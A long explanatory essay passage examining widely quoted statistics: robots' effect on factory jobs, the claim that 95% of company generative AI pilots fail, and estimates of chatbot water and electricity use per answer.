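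When the final version came out in 2020, two parts of MIT highlighted different numbers from it. In *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, written for the university's news office, Dizikes (2020) led with 3.3 jobs lost per robot and gave the local figure as 6.6. MIT Sloan, the business school, highlighted six. Dizikes also wrote that the employment ratio fell by 0.2 "percent" instead of 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who took that literally would calculate two lost jobs per robot, because 0.2% of a thousand workers is two.

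### Is the effect large?

Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens thought the coverage had exaggerated the study. In *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning Washington think tank, they pointed out that 670,000 jobs over 17 years is only about 40,000 a year. They also objected to Miller's statement that the study added to evidence that automation was a bigger threat than trade. Acemoglu and Restrepo had found that robots still had an effect after they allowed for trade, but they had also estimated that Chinese imports reduced employment about three times as much as robots did (2.5 times in the final version).

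Mishel and Bivens overcorrected when they treated all investment in information technology as automation. Employment held up or grew in places with more of this investment, so they concluded that automation as a whole had probably been good for workers. But information technology also includes design programs that help engineers, and the success of those programs is weak evidence about machines that do a welder's job. The economics blogger Noah Smith nonetheless found their rebuttal convincing. He argues in his Noahpinion post *American workers need lots and lots of robots* that automation has so far complemented people more than it has replaced them.

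Evidence from other countries is mixed. Graetz and Michaels compared industries in several countries and, as Acemoglu and Restrepo summarise it, found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. In the American study, wages fell. The study of Chinese households found losses in both jobs and earnings but did not express them per robot.

Germany, Japan and South Korea have more robots per person than the United States and a larger share of their workers in manufacturing. People also often cite this to argue that robots are harmless, but it is weak evidence because a country with a big car industry will have many robots and many factory workers anyway.

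Comparing individual firms can be just as misleading. Suppose two rival firms employ 100 people each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 120 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 50. A study of firms would link the robots to 20 extra jobs, but the two firms together would have lost 30. A study of commuting zones would include that loss if both firms were in the same zone.

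### The forecast of 20 million lost jobs

*How Robots Change the World* (2019), a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, estimated that up to 20 million manufacturing jobs worldwide were "set to be lost to robots by 2030". The BBC's headline of 26 June 2019, which Sequeira (2020) quotes, kept the words "up to". The report is also known for its figure of 1.6 factory jobs lost per new robot.

The total depends on a second forecast, which fewer people repeat. Oxford Economics expected the number of robots in use to rise from 2.25 million to as many as 20 million by 2030, with 14 million of them in China. The number had tripled over the previous two decades, or grown about 6% a year. Reaching 20 million would require growth of about 22% a year from 2019 to 2030.

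Robot numbers have grown far more slowly than that. The IFR counted about 2 million robots in Chinese factories in 2024, when China installed 295,000. To reach 14 million by 2030, China would have to add 2 million a year, nearly seven times as many, even if none wore out. China's installations were 54% of the world total, which was therefore about 546,000. At that rate from 2019 on, the world would have just over 8 million robots in 2030, again assuming none wore out. At 1.6 jobs lost per robot, the 6 million extra robots would replace fewer than 10 million jobs, about half the headline figure. Better AI could still speed up sales before 2030, but the increase would have to be very sudden.

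Oxford Economics reviewed its forecast in December 2024. Lambert (2024), in *AI and robots in 2025*, called the prediction of rapid adoption "on target" and admitted that the firm had underestimated generative AI. Lambert cited rising robot density, particularly in China and South Korea, but did not compare the number of robots with the forecast or count any lost jobs. Lambert also changed the original claim from "up to 20 million" jobs "set to be lost" to 20 million that "could be displaced", dropping the qualifier "up to" but presenting the outcome as possible rather than expected.

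### Did automation cause 88% of factory job losses?

The third number began as a claim about productivity. *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2015), by Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University in Indiana, attributed almost 88% of recent American factory job losses to productivity growth. It used an accounting model in which factory employment rises with domestic demand and exports and falls with imports and output per worker.

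Hicks and Devaraj first asked how many workers American factories would have needed in 2010 if output per worker had stayed at its 2000 level. Their table gives 20.3 million. Factories actually employed 12.1 million, so by this calculation higher productivity had left about 8.2 million jobs "not filled", more than the 5.6 million jobs that factories had lost. Hicks and Devaraj acknowledged that people would not have bought so many goods without higher productivity, and they called the calculation an illustration.

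They then divided the actual loss among the factors in their model. Productivity accounted for 87.8% and trade for 13.4%, while growing demand offset 1.2%. The shares add up to 100% because of how the calculation works, so the total doesn't show that each factor caused its share.

Susan Houseman of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organisation in Michigan, made the most detailed objection. Her 2018 paper *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* explains that government statisticians adjust output for quality. If buyers would pay 15% more for this year's computer than for last year's, 100 new computers count as 115 old ones. Houseman thinks the adjustment is correct, but it makes output per worker a very poor measure of automation.

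An invented example shows how far Ball State's first calculation can mislead. In 2000, 100 workers make 1,000 computers. By 2010, imports have taken half the market, and 50 workers make 500 computers, each of which counts as four old ones. Measured output has therefore doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. At the original rate of 10 computers per worker, that output would need 200 workers, so the calculation gives 150 jobs "not filled due to productivity". But the factory has automated nothing, and imports caused all 50 job losses.

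The real figures for computers and electronics look similar. Hicks and Devaraj found 3.9 million jobs not filled in an industry that had lost about 694,000, a result Houseman calls "absurd". The industry makes up only about 13% of manufacturing by value but accounts for most of the sector's growth. Its measured output rose by 19,257% between 1977 and 2016, compared with 45% for the rest of manufacturing.

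Houseman did a similar calculation to explain why factory employment had grown more slowly than other private employment since 1977. Productivity accounted for 85% of the difference with computers included and 39% without them. The calculation still can't separate causes, so she does not offer the 39% as the true share.

Trade alone can raise measured productivity. American furniture makers sent the cutting and sewing of upholstery to China, where labour was cheaper, and kept stuffing the covers in the United States. The work that stayed needed fewer people for each dollar of output, so measured productivity rose without any new machines.

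The economist Douglas Campbell (2017), in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, noted that productivity growth had, if anything, slowed after 2000. The same method applied to 1987–2000 would suggest that factory employment would have grown by 60% without productivity growth. Yet factories shed few jobs in the 1990s, so steady productivity growth does not explain why employment suddenly collapsed in the next decade.

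### Hicks's defence

Hicks and Devaraj had anticipated part of Houseman's objection. A factory can look more productive when it switches to cheaper foreign parts, so they subtracted changes in purchased materials from their productivity figures. They also compared their estimate of about 750,000 jobs lost to trade with academic research and found a close match after adjusting for the years covered and for jobs outside factories. The match supports their figure for trade, but it doesn't show that automation caused the other job losses.

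In an interview for IB Madison's *Debunking Trump on trade*, Hicks made a simpler argument, that American factories were making more than ever, so the cause of the job losses "surely cannot be trade". Houseman disputes that measure of output. Excluding computers, she calculates, manufacturing output was over 6% lower in 2016 than in 2007. Even record output would not rule out trade as a cause, because with fewer imports factories might have produced more and employed more people.

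The interviewer also contrasted the 87% of job cuts due to productivity with the "only 4%" of manufacturing jobs lost to trade. These percentages have different denominators. ASI Central (2017) quotes Hicks as saying that trade explained 13% of lost jobs, "which are less than 4% of all manufacturing jobs". The fair comparison is 88% for productivity with 13% for trade.

Hicks did not always repeat the report's caveats in his later statements. In a column for Ball State University, he wrote that 87% of the decade's job losses "were due to productivity gains" and presented this as the solution to a riddle. In that passage, he left out the report's warning that its count of unfilled jobs was only an illustration.

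Some estimates of jobs lost to trade need the same caution as Ball State's 8.2 million. The Economic Policy Institute attributed the loss of 3.6 million factory jobs between 2000 and 2007 to growing trade deficits, which is more than the 3.4 million jobs that factories lost in those years by Houseman's count. That is possible if factory employment would otherwise have grown.

Better evidence puts the effect of trade somewhere between these extremes. Houseman cites research that linked Chinese imports to a quarter of the fall in factory employment between 1990 and 2007, and another study that attributed 1.5 million lost jobs between 1995 and 2008 to a strong dollar. These estimates can't be added together, since a strong dollar also makes Chinese goods cheaper. Houseman concludes that trade and globalisation were the major factor in the job losses of the 2000s and that research has found little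 sign of a sudden rise in automation. Robots can explain only a small part of the loss, since even Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 400,000 lost jobs includes jobs outside factories.

### Yang, Warren and the fact-checkers

The dispute reached national television on 15 October 2019, when Democratic presidential candidates debated in Ohio. The CNN moderator Erin Burnett asked about jobs lost to automation, apparently referring to a Brookings Institution report. One of the report's authors later complained that the question had distorted its findings, according to NPR's *Fact Check* (2019). Senator Elizabeth Warren answered that the "principal reason" for job losses had been bad trade policy. The entrepreneur Andrew Yang, who had built his campaign around automation, replied that Americans could see self-service kiosks in every grocery store.

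The Associated Press' *Fact Checking Claims From the Fourth Democratic Debate* (2019) said Warren was "off" because economists "mostly blame" automation and robots. It cited Ball State researchers for the claim that automation was the "primary culprit" behind 88% of factory job losses. By then, the 88%, originally an accounting share attributed to "productivity", was being presented as the share caused by "automation". The article mentioned the Upjohn Institute's research only as the basis of Warren's claim.

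Other journalists then examined the fact check. Jordan Weissmann wrote in Slate that "no such consensus exists" among economists, and cited Houseman at length. According to the Upjohn Institute's summary, Paul Krugman wrote in the *New York Times* that the Associated Press was wrong and that trade caused a large share of the losses before the Great Recession. The Hill's *Warren, Yang fight over automation divides experts* noted that the Associated Press had cited one study in siding with Yang.

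Yang's campaign told PolitiFact, another fact-checking organisation, that the campaign was relying on the same Ball State research. Greenberg (2019), in *What's the manufacturing job killer, automation or trade?*, compared that research with Houseman's criticism and wrote, "We can't resolve the dispute." The economist Teresa Fort told Greenberg that trade and technology can't really be separated, because each can lead to the other. For example, a firm under pressure from imports may buy robots to survive, and better communications make it easier to move production abroad.

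Fort's point is a reason to doubt any exact percentage, including one that favours Warren. Warren's claim that trade was the main cause fits the research on factories in the 2000s fairly well. But she spoke of job losses in general, and Yang's examples were mostly cashiers and truck drivers. The Associated Press (AP) had much less support for saying that most economists blamed robots. In September 2026 Fortune's website still carried the AP's fact check with the 88% figure and no correction.

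## Do 95% of company AI projects fail?

Most of the figures so far make machines look more disruptive than the evidence supports. The best-known AI statistic of 2025, that 95% of companies' generative AI projects fail, errs in the other direction. People usually attribute it to MIT. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by Challapally, Pease and colleagues, a report from Project NANDA, an MIT group that was developing ways for AI agents to find and work with one another. The report's 5% is the share of organisations that had successfully deployed a custom AI tool. Most of the other 95% had never tried one, and the report doesn't count failed projects.

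### From a newsletter to the world's press

The claim began to spread early on Monday 18 August 2025, when Fortune published a newsletter headed "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing" (Estrada, 2025). Estrada had interviewed the report's lead author, Aditya Challapally, and described the research as based on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The report itself gives 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. The source of the larger numbers is unclear, but Fortune's website still carried them in May 2026.

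Few readers could check the claim against the report. Fortune's link to it led to a Google form where people had to request a copy, according to Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Sanders, a business writer, reports that filling in the form brought no reply and that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was still asking for a copy days later.

Wiblin goes too far in saying that the report wasn't publicly available anywhere, at least after the first day. According to an article from the newsletter Exponential View, reposted by the blog Cobazpost (2026), the Internet Archive shows that the report was on MIT's website from 18 August to 16 September. Some reporters had the text by 19 August, because Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes it.

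The wording changed quickly. A Forbes headline that Sanders collected, "MIT Says 95% Of Enterprise AI Fails", drops "generative" and "pilots". The software company SAS turned the result into a forecast in *Dodge the collision of lofty AI vision and failed integration*, which begins with an MIT estimate that 95% of AI projects "will fail". The engineering association NAFEMS wrote that only 5% of AI tools developed in-house reach full-scale rollout, but the report's 5% also covers tools bought from vendors.

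### Did the report cause the fall in technology shares?

Fortune's article appeared before the stock market opened on the Monday. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index ended that day almost unchanged, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Close Little Changed Amid Focus On Ukraine Meetings* (2025). On the Tuesday, the index fell by about 1.5%, the AI chipmaker Nvidia lost 3.5%, and the software company Palantir lost more than 9%.

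The best evidence that the report played a part in the sell-off is an anonymous trader's remark to the Financial Times, "This story scares people," which Tairov relays in *The Nasdaq 100 has one of its worst one-day drops since April*. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune's *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* that the report appeared to have sparked the sell-off "in part". Her colleague Nusca (2025) was less sure, writing in *Just don't call it an AI bubble* that the report might have started to sink in, "or maybe it's just a small correction".

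Investors had several other reasons to sell. On the day of the fall, Reuters (2025) did not mention the MIT study. It cited nerves about an upcoming speech by Jerome Powell, chair of the US central bank, and investors taking profits after a long rally. It also cited a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI was in a bubble. A day later, Reuters included the MIT study among "other factors". It also quoted a fund manager, Phil Blancato, who predicted that any hint of an interest rate cut would reverse the fall "pretty quickly".

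Blancato was right. The Nasdaq rose 1.9% on the Friday, when Powell spoke, and ended the week down only 0.6%, according to RTTNews. That recovered about three-quarters of what it had lost since Monday's close. If investors had concluded from the 95% figure that AI doesn't pay, a speech about interest rates should not have helped so much. AI companies' shares did fall much further than the market, so worries about AI probably mattered, but nobody can separate the report's effect from that of Altman's remark. Kahn (2025) argues plausibly in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that investors were already looking for reasons to sell.

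### What the 5% is a share of

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed people from 52 organisations, collected the 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed over 300 publicly announced AI projects. Their central chart shows organisations' progress through three stages.

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
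|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots and similar tools | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Every percentage in the table is a share of organisations. Elsewhere in the report, the authors attach the same 5% to several other denominators:

- They open by writing that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI.
- Two sentences later, 5% of "integrated AI pilots" are earning millions.
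- Further on, 5% of custom tools reach production.
- Directly under the chart, they refer to "the 95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

The idea that 95% of pilots fail came from the primary source, not from Fortune. Estrada quoted its sentence about the failure rate, and the headline is a fair summary of that sentence. The claim first changed within the source, between the chart and the text around it.

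The opening sentence also conflicts with the top row of the chart, where 40% of organisations had successfully implemented a general tool. The authors don't count this as a return because such tools mainly make individuals more productive and don't show up in profits. But they count a custom tool as successful if users or executives noticed "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". A productivity gain therefore counts as a success for a custom tool, but not as a return for a general one.

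*The GenAI Divide* also calculates the two success rates differently. For chatbots, it divides by the number of organisations that ran a pilot and gets about 83% (the rounded figures in the chart give 80%). For custom tools, it divides by all organisations and gets 5%. Dividing both by organisations that ran a pilot gives 80% for chatbots and 25% for custom tools, while dividing both by all organisations gives 40% and 5%. Chatbots still do much better, but the gap between 83% and 5% is partly due to the different denominators.

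The appendix has a second definition of success, which is deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets and returns measured six months after the pilot. Exponential View points out that someone interviewed in January could have started a project only three months earlier. Such a project could not have succeeded by this definition. The authors warn that six months may be too short and that they may have understated success.

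Two other figures in the report are hard to reconcile with any version of the 5% claim. In the report's sample, tools developed with outside partners "reached deployment" about 67% of the time and tools built internally about 33% of the time. The overall deployment rate must therefore lie between 33% and 67%, far above 5%. Yet a table in the report labels the same figures "% of Deployments", which would make them shares of the successful projects, and a failure rate can't be calculated from those. Estrada changed the comparison further by writing that internal projects succeed "only one-third as often" as purchased tools, when the report's figures show them succeeding half as often.

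She also wrote that more than half of generative AI budgets go to sales and marketing. The authors got that figure by asking executives to divide a hypothetical $100.

### Is the real success rate 25%?

Wiblin's main objection is that the 95% figure counts companies that never ran a pilot as failures. He divides the 5% of companies that succeeded by the 20% that ran pilots and concludes that a quarter of pilots worked, five times the reported rate. Exponential View does the same calculation.

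This is a better denominator, but the numbers are small. The authors say that their chart is based on interviews and that sample sizes varied. If it covers the 52 organisations, about ten of them ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. The success rate would then be about 20% or 30%, so a single interview could change it by ten percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval gives a rough idea of how far chance alone could have shifted a result. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The second row generously assumes that the study also used all 153 survey responses and that each came from a different organisation.

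| Sample | Ran a pilot | Succeeded | Success among all organisations | Success among those with a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | about 10 | about 3 | 2% to 16% | 11% to 60% |
| 205 | about 41 | about 10 | 3% to 9% | 14% to 39% |

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the calculation assumes a random sample. The authors recruited people at conferences and interviewed organisations that were willing to talk, and they acknowledge that such organisations may differ from the rest. They mention calculating confidence intervals "where applicable" but give none with the 95% figure.

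Wiblin overlooks a more basic problem with the 25%. It is a share of organisations, and an organisation can run many pilots. Suppose ten companies run five pilots each, and three of the companies have one success each. Then 30% of the companies have succeeded, but 94% of the pilots (47 of 50) have failed, and Fortune's headline would be almost exactly right. If each company ran only one pilot and the same three companies succeeded, the failure rate would be 70%.

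The authors asked executives in a questionnaire how many generative AI pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many were now deployed at scale. The answers would give a real failure rate for pilots, at least in this sample, but the report doesn't include them.

Wiblin is right that the report doesn't show that 95% of pilots fail, but his own summary also misstates its findings. He says that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit", but the authors also counted productivity gains that an executive had merely noticed. According to the written introduction to his episode, over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies regularly use tools like ChatGPT. In the report's text, that figure is the share of companies where workers reported regular use, though a chart in the report also wrongly presents it as a share of staff.

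Exponential View's replacement figure is no better supported. The newsletter suggests that between 10% and 40% of organisations with pilots succeeded, a range it got by asking several language models. It then considers the possibility, which it calls "a big if", that 15–20% of large organisations might already have been making measurable gains. If only 20% of organisations had piloted a custom tool, nearly all of those pilots would have had to work, unless gains from ordinary chatbots also count.

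### The authors' interest and MIT's reply

Challapally and colleagues blame the failures on a "learning gap", meaning that most AI tools don't retain feedback or adapt to how a company works. They recommend AI agents with memory and name NANDA among the frameworks that will help. Co-author Ramesh Raskar leads work at MIT on an "Internet of AI Agents", according to MIT Media Lab's *Ramesh Raskar*. Wiblin reports that the other three, who include a Microsoft product manager and a startup founder, also work on agents, and that the report does not disclose a conflict of interest.

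Kahn pointed out the possible incentive within days, but saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results. The authors' interest gives more reason to doubt their diagnosis than to doubt their data. People they asked to rate the obstacles to wider use of AI put unwillingness to adopt new tools first, and software with a better memory may not overcome that.

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, asked the project to release its full data or retract the report, according to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025). Exponential View wrote to the two MIT academics among the authors, Raskar and Pradyumna Chari, and got no answer. Tod Machover, faculty director of the MIT Media Lab, replied that the document was "a preliminary, non-peer-reviewed piece" that individual researchers had posted briefly for feedback, and that NANDA now operated within an independent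 foundation.

In December 2025 MIT's head of media relations, Kimberly Allen, confirmed that MIT investigators had been involved in the report and called it "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work". MIT did not say whether the 95% figure was wrong. Copies of the report with MIT's logo still circulate. In the summer of 2026 the MIT Media Lab co-hosted a programming competition called NANDAHack.

### Do companies make money from AI?

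A failure rate means little without a comparison. The software engineer Goedecke asks how often ordinary company IT projects fail, which the NANDA report does not address. Kahn cites two earlier figures for AI. The consultancy Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. These figures measure different things, since a company can keep a pilot going for years without abandoning it or putting it to full use.

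The share of projects that fail is also a poor guide to returns. If a company runs ten pilots at $100,000 each, and nine save nothing while the tenth saves $3 million, it has a 90% failure rate and is $2 million better off. To find out whether AI pays, researchers would need to compare the costs and profits of companies that adopted it with those of similar companies that did not. Even that comparison could overstate AI's effect, because well-run companies may adopt AI sooner and would have done better anyway.

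The amount companies spend on AI doesn't show how many projects fail either. Corporate investment in AI was more than $580 billion in a year, according to a Stanford report cited in Michigan Public's *Is AI 'one big bubble?'* (2026). Companies may spend that much because AI already pays, because they expect it to, or because they fear falling behind. In June 2026 investors still doubted the returns would come, and Alphabet's shares fell 5% in a day.

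The pilots in the NANDA report used AI models from 2024 and early 2025. AI agents can now do far longer and harder tasks, so even an accurate failure rate for those pilots would be a poor estimate for projects companies start today.

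## How much water and electricity does a chatbot answer use?

The two best-known claims about AI's environmental impact are that a chatbot uses a bottle of water to write an email and that it uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search. Like the 95% figure, both depend heavily on what is counted. Estimates made since 2025 mostly put an ordinary text answer at 0.2 to 0.6 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity. A 10-watt light bulb uses 0.6 Wh in under four minutes. Estimates for water range from 0.25 to 45 ml, depending on the model and on which water they include.

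### Half a litre for 10 to 50 answers

The water claim goes back to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), by Li, Yang and colleagues. They estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, consumed a 500 ml bottle of water for roughly every 10 to 50 medium-length answers, depending on when and where it ran. Their university's press release, Danelski's *AI programs consume large volumes of scarce water* (2023), gave the range as 20 to 50 answers.

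"Consumed" here means evaporated, which happens in two places. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water on site. Power stations also evaporate water, off site, when they generate the servers' electricity. The study adds the two together:

$$\text{water} = e \times (w_{\text{on}} + P \times w_{\text{off}})$$

Here *e* is the electricity that the servers use for one answer, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and each *w* is the number of litres evaporated per kWh in that place. *P* is the data centre's total electricity use divided by its servers' use, which allows for cooling and other overheads. For Microsoft's average US data centre, the result is

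$$0.004 \times (0.55 + 1.17 \times 3.142) \approx 0.0169 \text{ litres}$$

That is 16.9 ml per answer, or a bottle for every 30 answers. Only 2.2 ml of it evaporates at the data centre.

The estimate varies widely by location. It is 7.1 ml in Ireland and 47.5 ml in Washington State, where most electricity comes from dams and the study counts evaporation from their reservoirs. Much of that water would evaporate whether or not anyone used a chatbot. Andy Masley, an independent researcher who disputes many claims about AI's water use, calculates in *I might have found the specific way* that leaving out the reservoirs would cut the Washington figure to about 5.5 ml.

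The energy assumption matters even more, because the water estimate rises in proportion to it. Li and colleagues took their 4 Wh per answer from OpenAI's rough estimate for GPT-3, which was 0.4 kWh per hundred pages of text. Goedecke, in *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml*, objects that they treated a figure per page as a figure per request. But OpenAI's estimate probably left out the energy for processing the user's prompt and running the rest of the server, which gave Li and colleagues a reason not to scale it down.

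They also called 4 Wh conservative, because later research found that a model of similar size used about 16 Wh per request. According to Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog*, one of them, Shaolei Ren, has said that the 2023 estimate was too low by a factor of four, which matches the gap between 4 and 16 Wh.

### A bottle per email

The "bottle per email" figure comes from a separate calculation, though it looks like a garbled version of the first estimate. In September 2024 the Washington Post published Verma and Tan's *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, for which Ren had calculated that GPT-4 used 519 ml of water to write 100 words. The article referred readers to the 2023 study for the method, but the study's worked example is GPT-3. A reader who looked it up would find 10 to 50 answers per bottle and could easily conclude that the newspaper had misquoted the study.

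Ren's new calculation assumed 140 Wh per email instead of 4 Wh. If 140 Wh is the data centre's total electricity use per email, the study's formula gives about 506 ml of water, so the method probably hadn't changed.

The 140 Wh figure is very hard to believe. A server of the kind that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts. Masley points out that one short email would therefore have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds, yet these servers answer many people at once. The blogger hauntsaninja calculated in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* that the figure was 175 times what OpenAI's GPT-3 estimate implied for an email of that length.

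Masley thinks Ren scaled up from Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion, about 26 times as many, and multiplying Masley's figure of 5.1 Wh for an email written by Llama by 26 gives 133 Wh. But the same reports said GPT-4 used only about 280 billion parameters at a time, which would make the multiplier four. Masley also lists several less certain errors in the estimate and concludes that it was 50 to 250 times too high.

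Ren had said in a podcast that the energy figure was scaled up from smaller models, but he told Sentient, for *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, that it came from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a public calculator. Both accounts could be true if EcoLogits had scaled up in a similar way. Ren also told Sentient that the estimate was "time-specific, assumption-based" and should not be used to describe today's systems. EcoLogits now gives about 6 ml of water for an email.

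Most repeats of the claim kept the number but applied it more broadly. Crouse's *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (2024) names GPT-4 in the text but only "ChatGPT" in the headline. Masley found an engineering magazine that changed the email to a "100-word request", and a popular TikTok video that applied the one-bottle figure to every prompt. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) also generalizes the older estimate, giving 500 ml for 10 to 50 "AI responses" without saying that the estimate was for GPT-3.

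### Ten times a Google search

The electricity claim began as a remark about money. In February 2023, John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably "cost 10 times more" than a keyword search. The story, which VOA also carried, was about the expense of running chatbots, which Hennessy expected to fall quickly.

That October, *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023) applied the ratio to electricity, multiplying Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh for an average search by ten to get 3 Wh. Google had published its figure to rebut a claim that a search used half the energy of boiling a kettle, according to the post quoted in Naughton's *Googling vs boiling (contd)*.

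De Vries also did a second calculation, using the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers, which implied 564 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Dividing by 195 million daily requests gives 2.9 Wh per request, as Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026) explains. The close match made 3 Wh look well supported, but using 564 MWh a day would require every server to run at full power all day. SemiAnalysis had also assumed answers of about 1,500 words.

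Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, traced the claim to Hennessy and Google, and noted that Hennessy had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's costs. They checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a search, and only five called for caution or more transparency.

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI made a new estimate of the electricity used per answer by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. Epoch AI assumed an answer of about 400 words, or 500 tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces), and 100 billion parameters in use. Each token takes about two calculations per parameter, so the whole answer takes about 100 trillion calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do almost ten times that many in a second, but Epoch AI assumed that chips achieve only a tenth of their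 maximum speed. One answer therefore takes about a second of one chip's time. At 1,050 watts, including overheads, that uses about 0.3 Wh.

Two companies then published similar figures. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). Two months later, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini text prompt. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a newer estimate that includes part of the energy used to develop the model.

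| Source | What the figure covers | Wh |
|---|---|---|
| de Vries | ChatGPT request, early 2023 | about 3 |
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o, short question | 0.3 |
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o, with about 200 pages of text to read | almost 40 |
| Willison, quoting Altman | Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 |
| Ostrovsky | 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development | 0.6 |
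| Global Footprint Network | Median for reasoning queries of about 5,000 tokens | 3.9 |

The 3 Wh figure is about ten times too high for a short question in 2025, but roughly right for a long reasoning query. It may also not have been too high for some ordinary chatbots in 2024. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024.

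### What the company figures leave out

Altman gave no method, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether his figure of 0.34 Wh includes cooling, idle servers or long reasoning tasks. Google's study, which is far more detailed, includes cooling and idle machines but leaves out training and covers only text prompts.

To calculate Google's median, Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. They chose a median because a few very demanding prompts can distort an average. That makes sense for describing a typical user, but the median doesn't reflect how much electricity those demanding prompts use.

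Suppose a chatbot answers 90 simple questions at 0.2 Wh each and carries out 10 long tasks at 10 Wh each. The median request uses 0.2 Wh, the average is 1.18 Wh and the total is 118 Wh. A year later, each simple question takes half as much energy, but people request 20 long tasks instead of 10. The median falls to 0.1 Wh, while the total rises to 209 Wh.

Google reports that a median prompt uses 0.26 ml of water, or five drops, but it counts only cooling water at its data centres. Its study calls this "orders of magnitude less" than earlier estimates of up to 50 ml, although the 50 ml estimate from Li and colleagues included water used by power stations. Ren called the comparison misleading, and even Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, concedes that Google should have phrased it better.

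Gemini still uses less water in a fair comparison. It uses 0.26 ml on site, compared with the earlier study's US average of 2.2 ml. Generating its 0.24 Wh of electricity would evaporate another 0.75 ml at that study's US rate, bringing the total to about 1 ml, compared with the study's 16.9 ml. The French company Mistral reports 45 ml for a 400-token answer. Ren told CASW that all these numbers "can be correct within their own context", and that nobody knows the true footprint of a query.

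Leaving out the final training run may matter less than it seems. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 MWh, enough for 322 million answers at 4 Wh each, and by early 2023 ChatGPT was handling that many requests in under two days. But Google's figure also leaves out experiments and abandoned models. According to Ostrovsky, AI companies use many times more computing power on these than on final training runs.

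### Why total demand still grows

ChatGPT users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, according to UC Riverside. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per message, 2.5 billion messages would use 850 MWh a day. That is about 50% more than the 564 MWh in de Vries's calculation, even though Altman's figure per message is less than an eighth of de Vries's.

Even so, 850 MWh a day is only about 35 megawatts of steady demand. By mid-2026, AI computing used tens of gigawatts worldwide, hundreds of times more. Some of the difference comes from other companies' chatbots, and some from training, experiments and AI agents, which read and write far more text than a chatbot does for one answer. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year. If that continues, AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade,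 compared with the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry averaged in 2025.

Efficiency can add to this growth by making AI cheaper to use. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* describes this as a rebound effect that can easily cancel out the savings per query. It can therefore be reasonable to worry about new power stations even if a single question hardly matters.

### The data centre in Cerrillos

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a widely read book about OpenAI and its industry, contained a much larger error. Hao wrote that Google's proposed data centre in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents.

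Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, found the mistake by calculating the residents' daily water use per person. The book's endnote put their use at 5,097,946 litres a year, which is about 0.2 litres per person per day. Adults need to drink at least ten times that. Masley suspected that someone had recorded cubic metres as litres, which would make the residents' use look a thousand times too small.

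Hao and a Chilean collaborator investigated and found that the government document Hao had relied on used the wrong unit. Hao (2025) published the correction on 17 December, with the new calculation:

$$\frac{5{,}329{,}584{,}000 \text{ litres}}{5{,}097{,}946{,}720 \text{ litres}} \approx 1.045$$

The corrected sentence says the data centre could use more water than the population of Cerrillos. Hao thanked Masley and took full responsibility for not checking whether the document's numbers made sense. Masley praised Hao for being direct.

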